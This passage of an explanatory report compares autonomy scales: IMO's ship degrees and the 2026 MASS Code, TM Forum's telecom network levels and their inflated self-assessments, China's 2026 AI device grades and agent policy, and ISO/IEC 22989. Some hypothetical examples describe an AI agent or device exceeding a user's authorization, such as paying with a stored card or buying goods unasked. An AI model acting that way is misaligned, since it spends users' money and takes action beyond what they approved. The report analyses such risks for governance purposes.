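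In the first step of the review, countries volunteered to go through the treaties and record whether each provision applied to autonomous ships, whether it would prevent them from operating and whether it needed any action. In the second, they considered the best remedy, such as interpreting the existing text, amending it or writing a new instrument. IMO's safety committee finished its part in May 2021. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, its other committees finished theirs in July 2021 and May 2022.

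The countries didn't all read the degrees the same way. In comments to the safety committee in February 2021, IACS noted that the countries had relied on their own assumptions and interpretations to finish the work. IACS asked IMO to re-evaluate the degrees and recommended separate requirements for each function in which software or a remote operator replaces a person on board. Still, the countries had found many of the same gaps in the treaties, so the degrees had worked for that purpose.

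Agreeing on vocabulary before levels is easier than agreeing on both, but it can still take years. ISO took from January 2019 to June 2022 to complete its vocabulary for autonomous ships. During the drafting, IACS refused to support the terms because they didn't clearly distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous". It also objected to abbreviating "remote control center" as RCC, since sailors already use RCC for a rescue coordination center and might have to deal with both in an emergency.

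### From degrees to modes of operation

After the review, IMO still expected to build on its degrees. In 2021 it described a possible new code as "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". The group that drafted the code also had instructions to consider, if time allowed, whether to amend the degrees, according to *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS code*, a commentary by the law firm Haynes Boone. IACS reports that in June 2023 the safety committee agreed on several working terms, including "modes of operation".

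IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the committee adopted in May 2026, uses modes of operation in place of numbered degrees of autonomy. It still defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree", but its chapter of definitions contains no numbered degrees, and its certificates have no space for one. A mode of operation describes whether a ship's functions are running autonomously or by remote control, and whether people are on board. The ship can change modes between phases of a voyage.

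For each mode, the ship's owner has to describe which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs them, who supervises them and where everyone is. This information goes into a record attached to the ship's safety certificate. An entry for a hypothetical cargo ship might contain the following:

| Phase | Function | Performed by | Supervised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Avoiding collisions | Officer on board | Master on board |
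| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Navigation software | Officer on board |
| Open sea | Running the engines | Operator ashore | Engineer on board |

Under the 2018 scheme, this ship in the open sea would have features of Degrees 1, 2 and 4. With the record, nobody has to choose among them. The record resembles what the Defense Science Board had recommended for military robots, which was to divide work in a way that can differ by function and change during a mission. The Code also defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analyzing it, making a decision or implementing an action. These are essentially the four stages that Sheridan and colleagues proposed in 2000.

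Duties also depend on the function. The Code divides navigation into planning the voyage, being aware of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship has to meet the special requirements for a function only if that function is autonomous or remote. If software plans the voyage and the crew does the rest, the master has to approve the plan, but the requirements for autonomous collision avoidance don't apply.

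Some duties apply in every mode. A human master must be responsible for the ship and able to intervene, even on a ship that would have been at Degree 4. The master may be ashore, but has to be on board if anyone else is. The ship also needs at least one predefined fallback state for when it can't stay within its safe operating conditions.

Shipping Australia (2026) concludes that the ship, its software and the people on board and ashore form one connected system. That describes a modern ship better than a single number does, but it takes more work to write and read. Some delegates thought during the negotiations that the proposed records might need simplifying, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. The authorities in the country where a ship is registered approve its design and can waive chapters that don't fit its functions. So two countries could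 still treat similar ships differently, as they did with the degrees, though they would have to write down what they had approved.

People still refer to the four degrees. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, an insurer's guide written while the Code was a draft, explains the law to shipowners by going through each one. At the meeting that adopted the Code, one country spoke of possible strict liability for ships with "higher levels of autonomy", although the text under discussion had no such levels.

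### A trial period before binding rules

The Code took effect on July 1, 2026, but countries don't have to apply it. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). During an "experience-building phase" that follows, countries will send in data on how the Code works in practice, and IMO will look for evidence that it needs changes. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), work on a mandatory version is due in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force on January 1, 2032.

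IMO used the trial period to postpone questions it couldn't yet answer. The Code has only general provisions on training remote crews, with more detailed guidance to come during the trial and mandatory standards later. The Code also lets national authorities treat a control center on land as part of a ship's bridge. One delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether it could count as such, and wanted evidence from the trial before anyone relied on this provision.

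The trial started slowly. The working group at the May meeting ran out of time to draft its framework, so the committee asked for proposals to its December session. This meant that for the first months ships could operate under the Code without an agreed form for reporting what happened. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wanted common data and strict deadlines. Other delegations worried about burdening countries with few experts.

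The schedule has already slipped. In 2021 and 2022, IMO's committees were aiming for a voluntary code by 2025 and a mandatory one by 2028. At the May 2026 meeting, several delegations called the 2032 date for the mandatory code unrealistic and suggested 2036. The mandatory code depends on amendments to SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO ties these amendments to a four-year cycle, so missing a deadline by a few months can delay binding rules by years.

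Waiting also hurts the industry. IACS considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. Shipbuilders can't easily design for a safety certificate that doesn't exist yet. But they lacked requirements for matters such as testing, fallback and communications, which a firmer definition of Degree 3 wouldn't have supplied.

### A scale for discussion and a scale for binding rules

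People who use a scale for discussion can tolerate a lot of ambiguity. The IMO needed its member countries to consider remote control with a crew, remote control without one, and ships that make their own decisions. Four rough categories were enough to keep anyone from forgetting a case. Two countries that disagreed about where Degree 1 ended might describe a gap in a treaty differently, but both would probably notice it.

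A binding rule needs much more precision, because an inspector has to establish what a ship must do and a shipowner has to be able to predict this before paying for the ship. If the Code had attached duties to the degrees, a ship that changed degrees mid-voyage would also have changed duties, and owners would have had reason to argue for whichever degree was cheapest. Tesla benefited from a similar arrangement in California, where a system's SAE level determined whether its maker needed a testing permit.

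The two kinds of scale are hard to keep separate because people use familiar categories when they start writing rules. IMO nearly did this with its degrees of autonomy in 2021. It could change course easily because no certificate, insurance requirement or mandatory IMO treaty rule yet depended on them. The five years between the review and the Code also gave critics such as IACS time to propose something better.

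A government could use a rough scale for AI agents in the same way, to find which of its laws assume that a person reads a contract or approves a payment. It wouldn't have to wait for ISO to agree on the levels, and it could drop the scale after the review unless someone had already copied the levels into a statute.

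## Telecom networks: levels written by an industry consortium

Governments drew up the degrees of autonomy for ships through IMO, whereas telecom companies wrote their own levels through TM Forum, a consortium of network operators and their suppliers. In May 2019 TM Forum published a scale from L0 to L5 for networks that configure, repair and optimize themselves. By 2026 operators were quoting their levels to one decimal place, and there was good reason to think some of these public figures were too high.

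### Five activities on one scale

*Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019) borrows heavily from SAE's driving levels. It calls Levels 2 to 5 partial, conditional, high and full, and replaces SAE's "dynamic driving task" with the "dynamic network operations task". Its scale divides running a network into five activities: intent (setting the goal, such as keeping outages under ten minutes), awareness (collecting data about the network), analysis (working out what is wrong), decision (choosing a remedy) and execution (carrying it out).

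| Activity | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Awareness | People | People | Both | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysis | People | People | People | Both | Software | Software |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | Software | Software |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | Software |

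Level 5 applies to every situation and Levels 1 to 4 only to selected ones, so the scale, like SAE's, also depends on the operating domain.

The model that Sheridan and colleagues published in 2000 allowed each stage of a task to have its own level. In TM Forum's table, operators can automate the stages in only one order, with execution before analysis. The table has no column for an operator whose software diagnoses every fault but whose engineers type in every fix. That operator is at Level 0 for execution and Level 4 for analysis. A coding agent that finds a bug, proposes a repair and waits for approval would be just as hard to place.

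### A radio fault at Levels 2 and 4

3GPP, a partnership of standards organizations that specifies mobile networks, has a more detailed version of the scale. It splits fault management into eleven tasks (*7.3.1 Generic workflow*) and assigns them to people or software at each level (*7.3.2 Generic autonomous network level*).

Suppose a fiber link between a base station and its antennas breaks at 2 a.m. and nearby phones lose service. This one fault might set off dozens of alarms.

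| Task | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn goals into rules and check the results | Engineers | Software, in some situations |
| Collect and filter the alarms | Software, following engineers' rules | Software |
| Identify the fault and the equipment affected | Software, following engineers' rules | Software |
| Find the root cause | Engineers | Software |
| Work out the options and choose one | Engineers | Software |
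| Carry out the choice | Software | Software |

At Level 2, software traces the alarms to a single fault and identifies the equipment that has lost its connection. An engineer then works out that the fiber has broken and decides that neighboring antennas should cover the gap, and software changes the antennas' settings. At Level 4, software can do all of this without an engineer.

At either level, people still have to repair damaged fiber on site. 3GPP excludes physical repairs from the grade when the network has no working backup. This is reasonable, since software can't splice a cable, but a customer who hears "Level 4" may not expect the network to still need a repair crew.

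### Several related scales

The ITU approved a similar framework, Y.3173, in February 2020, less than nine months after TM Forum's paper. ITU's *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020) grades a network's "intelligence" rather than its autonomy. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Turkcell, the equipment maker ZTE and a Beijing university supported it. China Mobile had also helped to edit TM Forum's paper, along with Huawei and Orange, and BT, Ericsson and Telstra had contributed to that paper.

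The 3GPP and TM Forum versions of the levels don't match exactly. At Level 1, 3GPP's *5 Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* gives software part of the awareness task, while TM Forum's 2019 table leaves all of it to people. Two more industry groups, the NGMN Alliance and GSMA, have their own scales, according to Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026). GSMA's appeared only in March 2026. Seven years after TM Forum's table, the industry has a common vocabulary and similar levels, but several specifications of them.

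### Targets and self-assessment

Operators soon turned the levels into public goals. Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted fourteen operators that had announced plans to reach Level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. Dozens more signed a TM Forum manifesto on autonomous networks. In June 2025, TM Forum, Huawei, Telefónica and Orange launched a campaign called "L4 is ON", according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*.

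Ways to check these goals came later. In 2024 about two dozen operators tried a TM Forum questionnaire on fault management, and the results showed that it needed changes before anyone could compare scores. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, predicted that every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025 if they assessed themselves without external review, according to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*. TM Forum made its validation service generally available only in June 2025. Its *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes one aim of the service as letting early adopters "tout their competitive edge".

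A review from that November shows how validation works. Globe, an operator in the Philippines, answered eight questions about how it handles radio faults, each with four options from A, the most autonomous, to D. Its answers gave it a score of 3.41, which the reviewer lowered to 3.23 in TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025). Globe had claimed an A for intent on most types of fault, but its evidence showed software following predefined rules, which merits a B.

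The reviewer was more lenient elsewhere. When a security key was about to expire, Globe's system only notified someone, yet the reviewer accepted an A for generating a solution. This made little difference because security faults carried 2% of the weight. The reviewer also accepted an A for generating solutions to power failures, which carried 70%, despite finding no clear evidence that the system chose the best one. Validation corrected several inflated answers, but it still relied on judgment and on examples that the operator had selected.

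Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* puts the average score for fault management at 2.7, well below the validated scores of 3.6 to 4.0 that several operators announced in November 2025. Operators with low scores have little reason to publish them. Bain, a consulting firm that works with TM Forum, also reports that the average across all tested uses rose by about 1.1 points in a year, to 3.7. Some of that is real progress, but operators choose what to test, so an average can also rise because they pick easier tasks.

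Estimates for whole networks vary even more. TM Forum's March 2026 report placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while Bain placed most between 1 and 2. Accenture put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). TM Forum also acknowledged in its report that its evaluation tool was too subjective and too high-level.

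The most direct allegation of inflated claims comes from an executive at Blue Planet, which sells network automation software. The executive told Fierce Network that operators had probably "bumped up" their public positions to between Levels 3 and 4, and that one very large North American carrier had privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet didn't name the carrier, and it gains if operators believe they still have a lot to automate. But its account fits Qian's prediction and the gap between advertised and average scores.

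Some of the inflation involves no false answers, because a level can cover a very narrow task. TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum’s world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy* reports that the Malaysian operator DNB and its supplier Ericsson announced a "world-first" Level 4 validation that covered only the management of data throughput. Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management* reports that they added a validation for radio faults in November 2026. Another Blue Planet executive argues that automating a single function isn't Level 4 at all. TM Forum does grade one use at a time, so DNB's claim is correct, but people who read only the headline could think it describes the whole network.

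The same executive doubts that the levels still fit networks run by AI agents. Operators could test older automation over time, whereas generative models can hallucinate or compound their errors. TM Forum's table puts software that makes the decisions at the same level whether it uses well-tested rules or a new language model. The 2019 categories still describe who does the work, but they are very little help to an operator deciding whether to trust the software.

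### What members want from a shared scale

A supplier gains when all its customers understand "Level 4" in the same way, and gains more if its own product fits the description and its rival's doesn't. The weights in a questionnaire can also matter. In Globe's assessment, predicting faults counted for 15% of the score and carrying out remedies for 5%. If each letter grade were worth one point, a supplier would gain 0.15 points by being one grade better at predicting faults, but only 0.05 by being one grade better at carrying out remedies.

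There is no sign that anyone set these weights to favor a product. Huawei has had a large role, since its staff co-edited the 2019 paper and one of them was leading an update of the levels white paper in late 2025 (Vangjeli, 2025, *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*). The test laboratory EANTC scored Huawei's equipment at 3.6 to 4.0 (EANTC, *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*). But Huawei's competitor Ericsson has Level 4 validations too. Rivals in a consortium can stop each other from biasing a scale toward their own products, though they have less reason to make it strict, because a lenient Level 4 helps all of them sell.

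Farrell and Saloner compared ways of settling such conflicts in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). In their model, two companies each prefer their own standard but would rather share the other's than have none in common. In the market, each can commit irrevocably to its own standard and hope that the other follows, but if both commit at once, their standards are incompatible. In a committee, they negotiate until one gives way. The committee is slower but more likely to produce agreement, and on balance it does better even when speed is valuable. The companies do better still if they negotiate but remain free to go ahead alone, because the threat of a rival moving first puts pressure on them to agree.

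Farrell and Simcoe looked more closely at the negotiating in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012). They treat consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out at a cost to both until one concedes. A simplified version shows where the delay comes from. Suppose that a supplier gains 10 points if the committee chooses its draft scale and 6 if it chooses the rival's, and that each month without agreement costs both suppliers 0.25 points. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival concedes that month, multiplied by the 4 points at stake, covers the 0.25. In equilibrium each supplier therefore concedes with a probability of about 1 in 16 each month, and agreement takes about eight months on average:

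expected delay = (value of winning − value of losing) / (2 × monthly cost of delay) = 4 / (2 × 0.25) = 8 months

If buyers start to demand a particular level and the gap between winning and losing grows to 8 points, the expected delay doubles to 16 months.

In Farrell and Simcoe's full model, delay tends to select the better proposal, because a company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning and so holds out longer. But an immediate random choice can be preferable if the harm from waiting outweighs the gain in quality. Letting a neutral participant break deadlocks can work better than either method, even if that person can't tell which proposal is better. A committee on agent levels could give this role to a chair whose employer doesn't sell agents.

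### Simcoe's evidence from internet standards

Simcoe tested the idea in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers write many of the internet's protocols. The study covers proposals from 1993 to 2003, when the internet changed from a research network to a commercial one. The typical time to reach agreement roughly doubled over that period.

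Simcoe measured the commercial stake in each working group by the share of messages on its mailing list that came from company addresses rather than universities and nonprofit organizations. Proposals took longer in groups where that share was higher. Those groups might also have had harder technical problems, so Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes only as information or as experiments. Companies have less reason to fight over those documents, and commercial participation didn't slow them in the same way. Simcoe concluded that conflict over who would benefit had contributed to the slowdown.

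The study is good evidence about protocols from one organization, but it applies only partly to taxonomies. A company that loses a dispute over a protocol may have to rebuild its product, while losing a dispute over Level 3 may only require changes to its marketing. The stakes become comparable once contracts or laws depend on the level. The study therefore gives some support to agreeing on terms early, before much money depends on them. It doesn't measure whether the slower standards were better.

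Committees that write taxonomies can also avoid a long dispute by leaving a category vague, which protocol engineers often can't do. 3GPP's table uses "Human & System" for work that people and software share, and leaves the details of how they share it to each situation. The label could cover both software that waits for approval and software that acts unless someone objects, which Sheridan and Verplank put at separate levels. A consortium that leaves a category vague may publish quickly but leave the hardest boundary undefined.

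### Speed and practical knowledge

Supporters of consortia reply that these groups move faster than formal bodies and include people who have to make the standard work. TM Forum started its autonomous networks project in 2019 and published the levels that year. It then went from trial questionnaires to a validation service in about a year, whereas ISO's three ballots alone take eight months. The formal committees behind Open Systems Interconnection were much slower.

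The telecom case supports the claim about speed only weakly. The ITU, a formal body, followed less than nine months later with Y.3173, perhaps because one of the same companies was involved. The IETF, like the consortium, isn't a formal body in this sense, but it still slowed down as commercial interests grew. How much the participants stand to gain or lose may affect speed more than the type of organization does.

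The claim about practical knowledge is stronger. The 2019 paper included Telstra's experience of dividing its network into separately managed parts. Operators found the flaws in the first questionnaires by using them on working networks. TM Forum's *GB1059A RAN Fault Management Questionnaire v2.0.0* recommends that engineers who handle faults take part in the assessment. Bain found that the tool gave one Asian operator's technical departments, business departments and suppliers a common language for automation.

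The groups now writing protocols for AI agents can draw on similar experience. But the contributors named in TM Forum's 2019 paper all came from the consortium, from operators or from suppliers. They knew how engineers divide up a repair, and none represented the customers or regulators who might later rely on the grades.

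## China's 2026 grades for AI devices and rules for AI agents

On May 8, 2026, Chinese ministries launched a scale that grades phones, computers and other AI devices from L1 to L4. The same day, government agencies issued a policy on AI agents that sorts an agent's decisions by who may make them, rather than using levels. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) helped produce both documents, whereas telecom companies wrote the levels for their own networks.

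### Four grades for devices

Since about 2023, companies in China had been selling "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" without any agreement on what the label meant. 赛迪研究院 (2026), a research institute tied to MIIT, complains that companies abused the term and that their advertising did not match what the products did. The technology site Leitech (2026) mentions that sellers marketed 9.9-yuan toys as AI.

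China's official standards for grading the intelligence of "AI terminals", meaning devices, are the GB/Z 177-2026 series. The project was approved in June 2025 and took less than a year, according to SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Intelligence grading of artificial intelligence terminals Part 1* (2026) dates the formal release to April 30, eight days before the launch.

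The series has nine parts. The first two cover the framework and general requirements, and the other seven each cover one type of product: mobile devices, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones. All of them use the same four grades. The descriptions below follow Leitech's account, but the phone requests used as examples are invented.

| Grade | Name | What the device can do | Example |
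|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Response | Carry out preset commands | "Set an alarm for seven" |
| L2 | Tool | Use tools for a specific task, if the instruction is precise | "Find trains from Wuhan to Shanghai on Friday after 5 p.m." |
| L3 | Assistance | Interpret a complicated request, ask about unclear points, split the task into steps, use several tools and remember earlier conversations | "Arrange a weekend visit from my parents" |
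| L4 | Collaboration | No criteria yet | None |

Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it. A device either meets the criteria for a grade or doesn't, so it can't get a fractional score like the 3.23 that TM Forum's reviewer gave Globe.

### A phone and a pair of glasses

The standard covers five abilities: perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. A tester could look for all five in the request about the parents' visit:

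- For perception, the phone has to take in the spoken request and perhaps a photo of last year's train tickets.
- For cognition, it has to recognize that the request is incomplete and ask which weekend the user means.
- For execution, it has to use the calendar, rail and hotel apps in a sensible order.
- For memory, it has to recall from an earlier conversation that the father can't climb to an upper berth.
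- For learning, it has to stop suggesting late trains after the user has rejected two of them.

A phone that did everything except split the job into steps would stay at L2. The tester would also switch off the network to see what the phone could still do, because the standard assesses what a device can do both on its own and with help from the cloud. The standard requires some common scenarios but also lets companies demonstrate what is distinctive about their products. Companies could use that freedom to choose tasks that make their products look good, as telecom operators could when they picked examples for their reviewers.

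AI glasses have a harder time because most weigh between 40 and 80 grams, which leaves little room for a processor or battery. They usually send difficult work to a phone or the cloud. To allow for such differences, the standard adjusts its tests and thresholds to each type of hardware. This is fair to the makers of glasses, but it means that L3 glasses may be able to do much less than an L3 computer, and a buyer who sees the same label on both could easily assume they are equally capable.

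Some criteria may also be too closely tied to current technology. Gasgoo's *MIIT Releases National Standard for AI Terminal Intelligence Grading* (2026) lists chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps, among the requirements for an L3 car cockpit. If the standard requires this technique, a future cockpit that reached the same answers in another way would be hard to grade. Requiring only that the cockpit solve multi-step problems would avoid this.

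### The unfinished fourth grade

The drafters named L4 but left its criteria, and any higher grades, to later revisions. SESEC reports that they will specify L4 once the technology matures. Leitech expects L4 to involve devices that work together autonomously and respond to a situation before the user asks.

By waiting, the Chinese drafters avoided guessing which form of cooperation between devices would matter. They also kept companies and test laboratories from designing products and tests around such a guess. SAE, by contrast, defined Level 3 driving years before anyone could buy a Level 3 car.

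But leading companies easily reached the highest grade that had criteria. On July 17, ten weeks after the launch, MIIT announced the first test results. Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) reports that 66 devices from 17 companies received L3 certificates. They were 41 computers, 11 phones, nine televisions, three car cockpits, one pair of glasses and one speaker. Lenovo made 37 of the computers, so it received more than half of all the certificates.

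Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo and Honor all have L3 phones, so the grade can distinguish their phones from cheap imitations but can't help a buyer choose among them. Their marketing departments will want to advertise something better than L3, and the undefined L4 gives them an obvious name for it. An "L3+" or "L4-ready" phone would be like Mercedes's "Level 2++" car. MIIT can prevent this by defining L4 soon, but then it loses some of the benefit of waiting.

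### How a voluntary grade could become important

China's mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB and its recommended ones GB/T, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) explains. Only the mandatory ones are legally binding, though regulators and companies often refer to the recommended ones when they assess compliance. GB/Z 177 has a weaker status than either because GB/Z marks a technical guidance document, so a company can sell a phone in China without having it graded. SESEC thinks the series may later become a recommended standard, like China's driving automation levels.

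MIIT wants leading companies to try the grades first so that it can use their feedback to improve the standard. It also plans a catalogue of AI devices that incorporates the grades, and SESEC expects this catalogue to informally limit access to the market. A government office might buy only from the catalogue, for example, or an online shop might let customers filter by grade. Leitech compares the grades to energy labels on household appliances and predicts that shops will lose interest in L2 products. That would hurt small manufacturers of unbranded devices around Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market.

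Subsidies would have a more direct effect. 赛迪研究院 suggests that local governments could vary their trade-in subsidies according to a device's grade. If people received 600 yuan for buying an L3 phone and 300 for buying an L2 phone, the maker of the L2 phone would have to cut its price by 300 yuan to compete. Any later change to the boundary between L2 and L3 would then take money away from somebody, even though no law would require anyone to use the scale.

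Leitech worries mainly about unusual devices. It estimates that the Humane AI Pin, which replaced the screen with a laser projector, and the Rabbit R1, which used an AI model to operate phone apps, would barely reach L2. It adds that a smartphone standard written in 2007 would almost certainly have required a physical keyboard, which the iPhone lacked.

The comparison is a little unfair, because GB/Z 177 doesn't prevent anyone from selling an unusual device. Neither product fits neatly into the seven product types, so either might get no grade, which would matter if the catalogue or the subsidies became important. Leitech still considers the standard an excellent start and thinks its value will depend on how quickly the drafters revise it.

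### What a grade for intelligence leaves out

GB/Z 177 mostly grades what a device can do and doesn't grade its autonomy separately. Two L3 phones could both plan the parents' visit, but one might stop before paying for the tickets while the other paid with a stored card. Both would have the same grade, although only the second could spend the user's money by mistake.

In one respect, more human involvement helps a device reach a higher grade. An L3 device has to ask the user when a request is unclear, whereas an L2 device fails. It makes sense to reward asking, but someone who read the grades as autonomy levels would expect an L3 device to consult its user less.

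This hardly matters to a shopper who wants to know whether an "AI phone" deserves the name, because the shopper is paying for ability. An insurer, or a bank deciding whether to accept payments from phone agents, would learn very little from the grade. They need to know what the phone may do without confirmation, and the owner can change that in the settings.

An earlier proposal mixed intelligence and autonomy more openly. According to Leitech, a research report by China's Telecommunications Terminal Industry Association included an L5, at which a device could place and pay for orders without the user's confirmation. Such a device needn't be more intelligent than one that plans the same order and waits for approval. The final standard has no L5, which Leitech attributes to the limits of proactive service being unclear. For example, a device might buy a graphics card while its owner was still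 hesitating.

The problem could return with L4. If the drafters require devices to act together without being asked, a very capable system that always waited for its owner's instructions could not be graded above L3. With subsidies tied to the grades, the government would in effect pay manufacturers to reduce human control. The drafters could avoid this by testing whether devices can work together and reporting separately what they do without permission.

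### Three kinds of decision

MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued the policy on agents, called the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control. The government also wants agents to spread quickly, and aims for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027.

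The Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks on its own. Because this definition depends on capability, a system could count as an agent even if its owner made it ask before every action.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), which includes a full translation, shows that the Opinions call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision: those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorization and those the agent may make itself. The Opinions don't give examples. For an agent that buys office supplies, a company might sort decisions like this:

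| Kind of decision | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Signing a contract with a new supplier |
| Needs the user's authorization | Paying an invoice above 5,000 yuan |
| Made by the agent | Comparing prices and reordering printer paper |

One agent makes all three kinds of decision, so the company doesn't have to choose a single level for it. If the agent starts ordering too much paper, the company can move that decision up a row without changing the others. A regulator could also reserve one dangerous decision for people without regrading every product that can make it. The IMO's code for autonomous ships divides work by function for similar reasons.

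One disadvantage is that somebody has to sort all these decisions. The word "authorization" is also ambiguous, since it could mean approving each payment or ticking one box during installation that covers every future payment. The Opinions forbid an agent to exceed its authorization, but this is little protection if the user has authorized nearly everything. Small decisions can also add up, so fifty paper orders that the agent may place by itself could cost more than the invoice that needs approval.

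Users must keep the right to know and the final say, even for decisions the agent makes itself. This seems to rule out Levels 9 and 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where the computer decides whether to report what it did. A final say is also of little use after an agent has sent an email that nobody can recall. For such actions, the user would need a chance to object first, as at Level 6, or would have to give approval.

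The Opinions also propose tiers of regulation, based on where people use an agent and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide which uses to allow and could require filing, testing and recalls. For office and entertainment agents, they would rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. So an agent that only advises a surgeon could face stricter rules than one that runs a calendar on its own.

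### Whether the Opinions are binding

Accounts differ on the Opinions' legal force. In *China activates world’s first national AI agent governance framework*, Nair (2026) describes them as a binding regulation that took effect on July 15, 2026, and that requires developers to sort their agents' actions into the three categories.

The text doesn't support this, since it contains no starting date or penalties, and much of it consists of requests for agencies and companies to study, explore or encourage something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) both call the document guidelines. The Legal 500 calls it a policy document and says that China has no dedicated regulatory rules for agents yet. Nair's date probably belongs to separate, binding measures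 on AI companions that took effect in July.

Companies that run agents in China still have legal duties under existing rules on personal data, recommendation algorithms and generated content. Since March 2026, China's binding rules on AI ethics have also required outside experts to review the development of "highly autonomous" decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk. The Legal 500's summary of this category mentions no numbered level. Regulators can evidently base a duty on autonomy without a scale, but without one, developers may find it hard to tell whether a system is autonomous enough to need a review.

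The Opinions could lead to firmer obligations, because they support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and instruct the three agencies to monitor and adjust the policy. If one of those standards adopted the three kinds of decision, its drafters would have to define authorization.

### Names and identities before levels

China has made faster progress on terminology for AI agents than on autonomy levels for them. In October 2025, DigiChina's *Lexicon* found several competing Chinese terms for AI agents. Some used *dàilǐ*, which suggests acting on another's behalf, and others used *zhìnéngtǐ*, an "intelligent entity". The Chinese text of the Opinions, published by Sinocism, uses *zhìnéngtǐ*.

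MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) repeats the Opinions' definition almost word for word when it introduces GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part series on connecting agents. More than 70 companies helped write the series. It gives each agent a unique identity code and specifies how agents describe their capabilities, find each other, exchange messages and use outside tools. MIIT's explanation doesn't mention autonomy levels. Two agents can check each other's identity and work together without a shared measure of how independent either one is.

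Some people in China want to grade agents as well as devices. In February 2026, Shanghai's AI industry association (上海市人工智能行业协会) published a draft standard for comment, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法*. Its title describes a method for grading and testing agents' capability. Like the device standard, it is based on what a system can do, so a user would still need to find out separately what the agent may do without asking.

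## Autonomy scales for AI agents

Since July 2022, the international AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 has included an automation scale that adapts the driving levels to any AI system. Most people who now write scales for agents have gone back to the driving levels or started from scratch, so the same agent can have different levels on different scales.

### The automation table in ISO/IEC 22989

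ISO's table has seven levels, one more than SAE's:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | An operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but someone outside the system stays in control |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system does a specific job continuously, with someone ready to take over |
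| 4 | High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Full automation | The system does its entire mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control |

ISO uses "autonomy" much more narrowly than most writers on agents do. A coding agent that works unattended for a day has no autonomy in ISO's sense, because it is still pursuing the goal its user gave it. ISO calls such a system heteronomous, meaning it operates under outside control.

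ISO's table hasn't become the common reference. Nearly three years after it was published, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (April 2025) that the field still had no standardized way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. They adapted SAE's levels rather than ISO's. Zheng and colleagues compare their own levels with several earlier scales, but not with ISO's.

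One likely reason is that the table measures how much of a mission the system performs, while developers and users of agents mostly want to know when the agent will ask them something. An agent that asks before each payment and one that asks only when it gets stuck could both be at Level 4. The narrow definition of autonomy probably contributed too, since it excludes nearly every product that companies sell as an autonomous agent.

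ISO's committee could still revise the table. Amendment 1 to the standard deals with generative AI. *Information technology*, a project listing from the German standards institute DIN, shows that work on Amendment 2 began on October 26, 2025. The listing does not state the amendment's subject, so the amendment may not affect the table.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their levels on what the user does. They illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that has the same model and tools at every level. Each time, the user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

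| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps | Products at this level in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
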